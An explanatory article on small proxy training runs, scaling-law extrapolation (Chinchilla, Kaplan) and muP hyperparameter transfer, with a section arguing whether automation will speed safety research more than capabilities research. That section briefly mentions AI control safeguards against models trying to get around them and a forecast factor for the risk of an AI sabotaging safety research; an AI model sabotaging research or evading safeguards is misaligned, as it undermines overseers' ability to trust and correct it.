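# Small-scale proxy experiments and extrapolation in AI capabilities research

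## What proxy experiments are and why they matter for safety

A proxy experiment is a small, cheap training run used to learn something about a large, expensive one. Developers of large language models (programs that learn to predict text, and that underlie chatbots and coding agents) settle many design questions this way because a full-size run costs too much to repeat. How far they can trust the small runs determines how much computing power they need to make progress, and one hopeful argument about AI safety depends on that amount.

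In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was considering a change to its models' architecture, the layout of a neural network's components. A language model passes a signal through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the signal: x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l). An earlier proposal called Hyper-Connections widens the signal into several parallel streams, for example four, and the network learns a matrix at every layer to mix them. In preliminary experiments reported in *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that Hyper-Connections lowered the model's prediction error by 0.027, and that the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of this gain. Hyper-Connections added a negligible amount of arithmetic.

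A company gets roughly one attempt at a flagship model, so rather than rely on a preliminary result, DeepSeek first trained models with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Around the 12,000th training step, the error of the version with Hyper-Connections surged because its mixing matrices multiply from layer to layer. A matrix that amplifies the signal by 10 percent at each of sixty layers, for example, amplifies it about 300-fold in total. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the team measured peak amplification of about 3,000-fold, whereas a stable network would stay near 1. Xie and colleagues then required every mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to 1. The product of such matrices has the same properties, so the signal cannot grow uncontrollably, however deep the network is. This change kept the performance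 gain from Hyper-Connections and, with four streams, added 6.7 percent to training time.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the flagship that followed, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about sixty times as many as the test model, and includes the repaired connections. Measuring exactly how much the connections help at that size would require training a second such model without them, and the small runs are meant to avoid that expense.

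### The vocabulary

In a training run, a network reads text in fragments called tokens and predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve the predictions. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. By that rule, the company Hugging Face used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens.

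The prediction error in DeepSeek's experiments is the loss, the standard measure in this field. It is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A drop of 0.027 means that the model gives the right token about 2.7 percent more probability on (geometric) average, and developers adopt changes that produce even smaller drops.

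Hyperparameters are settings that people choose rather than values the network learns. The learning rate, for instance, sets how large each adjustment is, and the batch size sets how much text the network reads between adjustments. Architecture, data and hyperparameters together make up the training recipe.

The target run is the large run whose outcome a developer wants to predict or improve. A proxy run is a much cheaper run used to predict that outcome. An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one component of a recipe to measure the effect. Most ablations are proxy runs, since few people can afford to do them at full size.

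König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write down exactly what the developer is after. If ψ is the target recipe, a is a change to it and y is an outcome such as loss, then the effect of the change is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. A proxy run measures the same difference for a scaled-down recipe, ψ′. A careful experimenter can make that measurement as precise as the budget allows and still not know whether it holds for ψ. As König and colleagues point out, no quantity of small runs can settle this, and somebody has to check at a larger scale.

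*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face used proxy experiments to develop SmolLM3. The team started from a design that already worked, changed one thing at a time, kept whatever helped, and tested the next change against the improved version. Its standard proxy was a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs. That is 288 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of the 276,480 used for the target run. For other questions, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model but stopped at 100 billion tokens. It ran over a hundred ablations, which together with debugging used more than half as much compute as the target run.

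One of these ablations concerned attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads working in parallel, and each normally stores its own record of those tokens, which takes up memory. Hugging Face tested whether the heads could share records. A model with 32 heads performed clearly worse when they shared only one or two records, but with four, eight or sixteen it roughly matched the version without sharing. Separate records add parameters, so the team removed two layers from the version without sharing to keep its size from giving it an unfair advantage. Hugging Face used shared records in the final SmolLM3 model.

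### Three jobs for a proxy run

Developers use proxy runs to predict an outcome, choose settings and rank alternatives. A method can do one of these jobs well and another badly, although people often speak of "extrapolating from small runs" as a single skill. L(r, h, C) denotes the loss that a recipe r reaches with hyperparameters h and compute C.

Predicting an outcome means estimating the loss L itself at the target's compute. A developer who knows the loss in advance can decide whether the run is worth paying for and notice early if something has gone wrong. To make the estimate, developers train models at several small sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. *ArchSpace* (2026) sets out the full procedure for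 two current architectures: train at five compute budgets, fit the curve, then test its predictions on runs larger than any used in the fit.

A developer choosing settings wants the h that makes L smallest at the target's compute, and the level of the loss hardly matters. This is hard because the best setting changes with scale. The best learning rate, for example, usually falls as models grow, so the small model's value will be wrong for the target, and the developer needs a rule for how it shifts. *ArchSpace* varies learning rate and batch size at every rung of its ladder for this reason.

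Ranking two recipes, r₁ and r₂, requires even less information. The developer needs only the sign of L(r₁) − L(r₂) at the target's compute, and an error that affects both recipes equally cancels out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a typical decision of this kind. The developers tested a new way of combining the outputs of earlier layers on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.017 and a school-mathematics score rose by 4.9 points, so they included the component in the final model.

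Rankings from small runs can still change at larger scale. One recipe may improve faster with compute than another and overtake it beyond the largest proxy. The small-scale comparison may also have been unfair. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) shows that slight changes to the learning rate can alter which dataset appears to be best. Proxy experiments can also be used to predict outcomes other than loss. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for a measurement on a small model, for example one with 1 billion parameters, that tracks the reasoning scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, so that developers can compare datasets without training a large model on each.

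Hugging Face's working rule for ranking changes is to reject those that hurt performance at small scale and to run longer tests on those that help before trusting them. DeepSeek's experience with Hyper-Connections supports the longer tests. Rejecting a change after a bad small-scale result is easier to question, since an idea could in principle hurt small models and help large ones, and a developer who follows the rule would never find out.

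### The safety advantage

Proxy experiments are more than an engineering concern because AI companies plan to automate research. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such systems could do capabilities research, which makes AI more able or cheaper to run. They could also do safety research, which is meant to keep AI from causing harm, for instance by working out what goes on inside a model (interpretability) or by building safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them (AI control).

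The order in which the two speed up could matter a great deal. The scariest scenarios, in the view of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, are those in which fast AI labour massively accelerates capabilities while the work of making the systems safe still waits on slow, scarce humans. (Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the intended goals.)

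The safety advantage is the claim that things will tend to go the other way. It rests on the idea of compute intensity, which is how strongly a field's progress depends on experiment compute (computation spent on research runs, as opposed to the final training of released models or serving users) relative to research labour. The argument runs:

1. Automation multiplies research labour faster than it multiplies compute.
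2. When labour grows faster than compute, a field with lower compute intensity speeds up more.
3. Safety research has lower compute intensity than capabilities research.
4. So automation speeds up safety research more than capabilities research.

The first premise is plausible because a company can copy a working AI researcher in minutes, while chip factories and data centres take years to build. The copies also need chips to run on, but each software improvement yields more labour from the same chips.

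Suppose two projects each take ten months. The first needs nine months of thinking and coding and one month of waiting for experiments, while the second needs one month of thinking and coding and nine of waiting. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the first project would take 1.9 months and the second 9.1. This assumes that better thinking cannot shorten the experiments, and economists would want to know how far that is true.

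The argument depends most on premise 3, which its defenders have argued for mainly in online discussion, from their impressions of the field. They observe that few safety experiments approach the scale of training a leading model, and that a shortage of people seems to limit safety research more than a shortage of chips. They add that researchers might solve a large part of the alignment problem through theory alone, without compute, whereas purely theoretical capabilities research is hard to picture. One defender admits to not feeling well informed about how much compute matters to safety work.

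Defenders usually make this argument in reply to pessimists, who say that once AI systems automate AI research, progress will be too fast for anyone to solve alignment in time. Defenders reply that the same systems can accelerate alignment work, perhaps by as much, and perhaps by more if compute bottlenecks slow capabilities research more. This claim is about how much a field gains from extra labour, not how much labour it gets. Companies now assign most of their human researchers to capabilities and may well do the same with AI researchers. A defender can grant that and still hold that a small share of a vastly larger workforce would achieve more in safety than in capabilities.

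An informal forecast of which research areas AI will speed up tenfold first puts numbers on these intuitions. It covers five safety areas (interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities) and five capabilities areas (pre-training algorithms, post-training, data generation, agent scaffolding, and training and inference efficiency). The forecaster gave each area a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, blending personal judgement with ratings from three language models. Higher scores mean easier to speed up through automation. Averaging the published scores within each group gives the following:

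| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
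| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

So the forecaster accepts premise 3 but still expects most capabilities areas to speed up first. Safety scores better only on compute, and capabilities' advantage on clear feedback alone more than offsets that. With these scores, the compute factor would need a weight of about 5.4, more than twice its current weight, for the safety and capabilities averages to be equal. These numbers are rough because they come from about a week's work, and the forecaster warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. Even if safety research does have an advantage on compute, it could fall behind for other reasons. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* goes further and disputes that alignment research will become more productive as AI grows more capable.

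One critic thought the forecast was too optimistic about capabilities research. When AI systems can do a week's work, the obvious way to test a new one is to give it a week's work, but waiting a week for each result slows research. Researchers would then need a faster proxy for capability. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, already has the loss as a proxy, but most other areas have no equivalent.

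Pre-training also scores worst on compute of the ten areas in the forecast, at 2.12. Its overall score of 5.37 is lower than those of interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities. Yet DeepSeek, Hugging Face and the others manage to do this kind of research with proxy runs.

The main objection to premise 3 is that it may compare how much compute capabilities and safety research use, when the argument needs a comparison of how much each requires. A company with an enormous cluster will use all of it, and will run its tests on models with 27 billion parameters if it can, because larger tests are more reliable. The same researchers might have found the same improvements almost as fast with a tenth of the chips and far more labour to design and interpret smaller experiments. If so, capabilities research is less compute-intensive than its spending suggests, and the gap that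 premise 3 describes is narrower than it looks.

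## Predicting a large model's loss from small runs

Of the three uses of proxy runs, predicting the target model's loss has the best track record. Developers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the small runs and extend it to the target.

### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the scaling law that later work most often takes as its reference point:

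L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from their runs.

E is the irreducible loss, the average loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so such a predictor would often give the next token a probability below 1. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss, which more parameters, data or compute can remove. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks. With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by 21 percent (2^−0.34 ≈ 0.79), and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18 percent.

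The compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is approximately C = 6ND FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this formula against a detailed count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10 percent.

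A fixed budget C therefore fixes the product of N and D, and a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best split satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives

N_opt = G(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β),

where G is another constant. The exponent a tells a developer how much of a bigger budget to spend on a bigger model. If α equals β, then a is 0.5, and parameters and data should both grow with the square root of compute.

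### Fitting and checking it

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They modeled the best model size as growing with compute to the power a, and estimated a in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted a formula for loss, based on model size and number of training tokens, to all the final losses, which gave 0.46. Only the third method also predicts the loss itself.

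To fit the curve, a computer searches for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones on a logarithmic scale. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the team started it from 4,500 combinations of constants. They also chose an error measure that gives little weight to runs far off the curve. When they let these outliers count for more, the curve followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger runs badly.

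Including E matters a great deal for long extrapolations, because curves with and without it can look alike over a short range of compute and still separate far beyond it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds that nearly all studies that leave E out report a loss proportional to about C^−0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the whole loss by 11 percent, however low it already is. When E is included, only the part of the loss above E shrinks, but it shrinks faster. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give an exponent of about −0.18 for this part, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

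The last step is to train a model larger than any in the fit and compare its loss with the prediction. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* with a 901-million-parameter model, using about three times the largest compute budget in their fit. They trained it once, with settings taken from their scaling laws, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. A threefold extrapolation is a mild test, though, and developers usually want to extrapolate much further.

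### A worked example

Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With their published constants, the predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula to the same experiments and got different constants:

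1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97.

They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They could read each loss to within about 0.01, and left five outliers out of their main fit. The table shows how the prediction changes under four sets of constants.

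| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| The same, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main fit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| The same, with the five outliers | 1.890 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 2.01 |

Rounding explains some of the differences. The published β is 0.28, but the paper's source files contain the more precise value 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by 15 percent.

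The original fit also stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them. This made the values so small that the fitting algorithm halted before it reached the best constants. The resulting confidence interval for a was implausibly narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. The fitted formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods and the refit give about 20, which is roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

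The five outliers are runs with very little data for their size. Including them raises B from 2,085 to 12,530, but the predicted loss rises by only 2 percent because the other constants shift to compensate. Badly determined constants are therefore adequate for a rough prediction of the loss, but not for estimating how much better models can get. Chinchilla still has 0.25 of reducible loss under the published constants and only 0.16 under the refit.

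The best model size is also uncertain. For Chinchilla's budget, the unrounded original constants give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, whereas the refit gives 73 billion and 1.3 trillion. But if the refit is right, the 41-billion-parameter model's loss would be only 0.003 higher. Loss changes slowly near the best split between parameters and tokens, so a developer can miss the best size by almost a factor of two with little effect. Larger errors, like those the field made in 2020, raise the loss more.

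The gap between 1.94 and 1.97 is fairly large when comparing recipes. DeepSeek's Hyper-Connections lowered the loss by 0.027, so a developer who predicted the loss with and without them from two separately fitted curves could easily conclude that they raise the loss.

### What a ladder costs

Researchers often call a series of runs at increasing compute budgets a ladder. Suppose a developer trains five models at each of five budgets: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent of the target run's compute. Together they use 5 × 1.44 = 7.2 percent of the target's compute, with the runs at the largest budget accounting for 5 points. Without those runs, the ladder would use only 2.2 percent, but the developer would have to extrapolate about 330-fold beyond the largest run instead of 100-fold. For Chinchilla, the full ladder would have used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of what Hugging Face later used for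 the final training of SmolLM3.

This figure excludes the compute used for tuning. Porian and colleagues used 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP on a ladder of runs with a constant learning rate, which let one run supply losses for many training lengths. When they lowered the learning rate on a schedule matched to each length, every length needed its own run and the compute doubled. Their search for good learning rates and batch sizes took another 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the constant-rate ladder, although they later concluded that a fourteenth of the search compute would have been enough.

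A ladder also predicts the loss of only one recipe. According to König and colleagues, several groups found that scaling laws for model and data size hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same. Building a separate ladder for each of ten recipes would take 72 percent of the compute used to train the target model. This is why teams such as Hugging Face test most changes at a single small size. It is also why capabilities research can require a lot of compute even when predicting one recipe's loss requires little.

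### The record

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. OpenAI fitted loss to training compute C with L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. A formula in compute alone works only if N and D grow together by a fixed rule. Using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results. Five runs at a ten-thousandth of the target's compute would together use 0.05 percent of that compute.

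OpenAI says it predicted GPT-4's loss with high accuracy, and its chart shows the model on the fitted curve. But the company kept the model's size and training compute secret, so nobody outside can reproduce the prediction. Companies also choose which predictions to publish, and they have less reason to publish the ones that missed.

As mentioned earlier, DeepSeek's developers predicted the performance of their 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues report that DeepSeek found parameters and data should grow roughly in proportion, but that better data called for fewer tokens per parameter. A ratio fitted on one dataset may therefore not suit another.

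Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on how far predictions extrapolate beyond the fitted runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which discusses the problem that different scaling laws can fit the same runs, cites a project called Delphi that extrapolates 300-fold beyond its fit.

*Skaling* (2026) measures how prediction error grows with extrapolation distance. On one collection of runs, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had about three times as much error in the farthest extrapolations as within the fitted range. Fitting it to only an L-shaped part of the grid of model and data sizes made the error in the farthest extrapolations another four times larger. A newer formula, which ties the effects of model size and data size together, cut that error by 84 percent when both formulas were fitted to the L-shaped part, but by only 6 percent when both were fitted to the full grid. The choice of runs may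 therefore matter more than the choice of formula.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on much more data, because a small model is cheaper to run once people start using it. SmolLM3, for example, was trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter. To predict the loss of such a model from a ladder of small runs at 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would have to extrapolate to both a larger budget and a far higher ratio of data to parameters.

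### How the field got the balance wrong

The best-documented failure of extrapolation comes from the 2020 paper that popularized scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data.

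Developers followed this advice for about two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules directly at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. The older rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better. The gap between the rules is modest at that budget but grows with scale. At Chinchilla's budget, which is 588 times larger, the older rule's exponent of 0.73 gives about 490 billion parameters, while their exponent of 0.50 gives about 69 billion.

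Chinchilla was the large-scale test, using the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0. Chinchilla also used a slightly different mix of data and a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of model size and data quantity, but it led the field to train smaller models on more text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, credit this change with a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency by 2023.

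Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the small runs' misleading results. Training works better if the learning rate falls towards the end, but Kaplan and colleagues had set it to fall over about 131 billion tokens, so short runs ended before it had dropped much. This would make training on less data look worse than it is.

Porian and colleagues tested the explanation by recreating the 2020 setup and correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. These are their results on a dataset of web text:

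| Setup | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup recreated | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer included in compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Decay removed, other training settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The recreated exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their batch size.

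The last layer of a language model turns its internal signal into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 analysis left this layer out of both the parameter count (N) and the compute (C). The omission hardly matters for a large model, but in the smallest models the layer accounts for about 90 percent of the computation. Leaving it out makes small models appear to have fewer parameters and use less compute than they do, which stretches the scales for N and C by the same amount and pulls a slope of 0.5 towards 1.

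Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 setup it lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For some small models, the best training length was shorter than the warm-up, so they had to train on extra data to finish it. Small models therefore appeared to need a lot of data, which made the need for data appear to grow slowly with scale.

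The batch size was also the same for every model, about half a million tokens. With batches that large, small models got only a few hundred parameter updates in an efficient run. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one further optimiser setting for each model size brought the exponent to 0.497. The tuned runs reached Hoffmann and colleagues' answer with a constant learning rate after warm-up. Hoffmann and colleagues had corrected the mistake, but the learning-rate decay they blamed for it was mostly not the cause.

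Pearce and Song reached part of the same conclusion with almost no training. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and calculated the exponent Kaplan and colleagues would have found at their model sizes without counting embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens. Embeddings grow in proportion to the network's width and the other parameters grow roughly with its cube, so embeddings make up most of a small model. The simulated exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left embeddings out.

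Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to the counting error. Porian and colleagues object that this explanation leaves out the warm-up problem and cannot account for the original 0.88. Their step-by-step corrections are the better evidence, because their experiments were about a thousand times larger and changed the warm-up directly. Both groups agree that learning-rate decay was not the main cause.

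All of these errors affected small models most, so they changed the slope that developers extrapolated. An error that affected every model equally would only have shifted the line. Either larger runs or better small ones would have revealed the problem. The largest compute budget in the corrected ladder of Porian and colleagues was about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's, yet the ladder predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute to within 15 percent of the size DeepMind chose. The ladder and the tuning together used about 0.06 percent of Chinchilla's training compute.

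Porian and colleagues knew the right answer before they started, but a team in 2020 would not have known when to stop making corrections. A smooth loss curve would not have shown that errors remained, since Kaplan and colleagues reported a nearly perfect power law for loss with the flawed setup. When Porian and colleagues recreated that setup, the poor training settings raised the loss while the missing layer lowered the apparent compute. The two errors almost cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute lay nearly on top of the corrected one, even though the two setups led to very different estimates of how large a model to train.

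## Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

Porian and colleagues got the right answer from their small runs only after they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model size. This is impractical for the target model, because each setting tried would require another full training run. Developers instead tune a small model and convert its settings for the large model, a method called hyperparameter transfer. They can derive the conversion rule from the arithmetic inside the network or fit it to the best settings of many small models.

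### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A network's width, n, is the number of values each layer passes to the next. A hidden layer (any layer between the first and the last) computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of n inputs, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Standard initialization therefore gives the weights a variance of 1/n, or a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the typical output size at about 1 for any width.

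Training stops the terms from cancelling. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so an update that raises y increases the weights on positive inputs and decreases the weights on negative ones. Every term then pushes y the same way. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, however small its gradient is. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the output changes by

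η(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ ηn.

Doubling the width doubles this change, although the output itself is no larger than before.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers with a simpler optimiser and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. The learning rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest one.

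Lowering the learning rate for the whole network only partly solves the problem. In the embedding layer, each token selects its own set of weights instead of summing over n terms, so the layer's output changes by about η per step at any width. If the learning rate is low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide network, the embeddings barely learn. Yang and colleagues found that wide language models with one tuned learning rate still did worse than models of the same width with a separate rule for each type of layer.

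### The muP rules

A parametrization is a set of rules for changing initial weights, learning rates and fixed multipliers as a network gets wider. The maximal update parametrization, or muP, follows from three requirements. The signal inside the network should keep a typical size of about 1 throughout training, the network's outputs should not grow with width, and every weight should change as much as possible without making training diverge. For the Adam optimizer, these requirements give a rule for each type of layer.

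In the embedding layer, one weight determines each value, so the weights should have a typical size of 1 and change by a fixed amount per step. Neither the initial variance nor the learning rate depends on n.

In the hidden layers, the initial variance stays at 1/n, as in standard initialization. Each update changes the output by about ηn, so the learning rate η has to fall as 1/n.

In the output layer, training aligns the weights with the signal, so the n terms add up instead of cancelling, and the weights need a typical size of 1/n. A developer can get this with an initial variance of 1/n² and a learning rate of η/n. Alternatively, the developer can keep the variance and the learning rate constant as n grows and multiply the layer's result by 1/n. The two versions are equivalent under Adam, because its step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. The stored weights in the second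 version move by about η per step, and the multiplier reduces the effect to about η/n, the same as in the first.

muP also changes attention. A head decides how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of d numbers pairwise and adding up the products. Standard models divide the sum by √d, which is right for unrelated lists. Training makes the lists correlated, so muP divides by d.

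Suppose a developer tunes a model of width 256, finds that a learning rate of 0.0032 works best, and wants to train a model of width 8,192, which is 32 times as wide. The rules give these settings:

| Layer | Setting | Width 256 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Initial variance | 1 | 1 |
| Embedding | Learning rate | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Hidden | Initial variance | 1/256 | 1/8,192 |
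| Hidden | Learning rate | 0.0032 | 0.0001 |
| Output | Initial variance | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Output | Multiplier | 1 | 1/32 |
| Output | Learning rate | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |

The hidden-layer learning rate falls 32-fold, from 0.0032 to 0.0001. In the small model, one step can change a hidden layer's output by about 256 × 0.0032 = 0.82. In the large model, the change is the same, at 8,192 × 0.0001 = 0.82. If the developer had kept the rate at 0.0032, one step could have changed the output by about 26, when its typical size is 1.

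At equal depth, the large model's hidden layers have 32² ≈ 1,000 times as many weights, so a tuning run on the small model takes about a thousandth as much compute per token.

### The test on GPT-3

Yang and colleagues tried the rules on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a proxy with 40 million parameters. They trained the proxy 467 times with random combinations of the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and four other settings. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, while the target used 300 billion. By the rule C = 6ND, the search cost

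(0.04 × (350 × 4 + 117 × 16)) / (6.7 × 300) ≈ 0.065

of the target run, which Yang and colleagues round to 7 percent. The same compute would have paid for about a fifteenth of one full-size run. About a fifth of the proxy runs diverged, which hardly matters when each one is so cheap.

With the transferred settings, the target reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when the team retrained the model with its original settings. It also performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks. The 0.05 difference in loss is nearly twice what DeepSeek gained from Hyper-Connections. But the two runs also differed in other ways. The retrained baseline mistakenly used an older method of representing token positions, the team trained the new model at higher numerical precision after it repeatedly diverged, and the learning rate followed a different schedule.

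The smaller experiments are better controlled. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, the team gave two tuning methods the same compute. Direct tuning tried five settings on the full model, while transfer tried 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer. Direct tuning was also less reliable: its 25th-percentile score was 33.62, compared with 35.27 for transfer. When the team copied settings from the proxy without muP, training diverged.

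A narrow proxy is useful only because its best learning rate is already close to the large model's while its loss is still much worse. If the best learning rate and the loss converged at the same width, a proxy wide enough to tune on would perform as well as the large model, and nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the best learning rate converges at a much smaller width than the loss. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) notes that a best setting can converge as networks widen, but too slowly to be useful. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), proofs that learning rates transfer exist only for restricted cases, such as networks whose layers are all linear.

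### The dispute over why transfer works

Developers adopted muP without waiting for a proof. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use variants of muP. It also reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest it used muP.

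In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that all four parametrizations they tested allow settings to transfer across width, contrary to Yang and colleagues' argument that muP is the only one of its kind that does. They trained tens of thousands of models with three optimizers, and the largest model had 26.8 billion parameters. With Adam, the best results came from standard initialization and a learning rate that stays constant across widths for the embeddings and falls in inverse proportion to width for the hidden and output layers.

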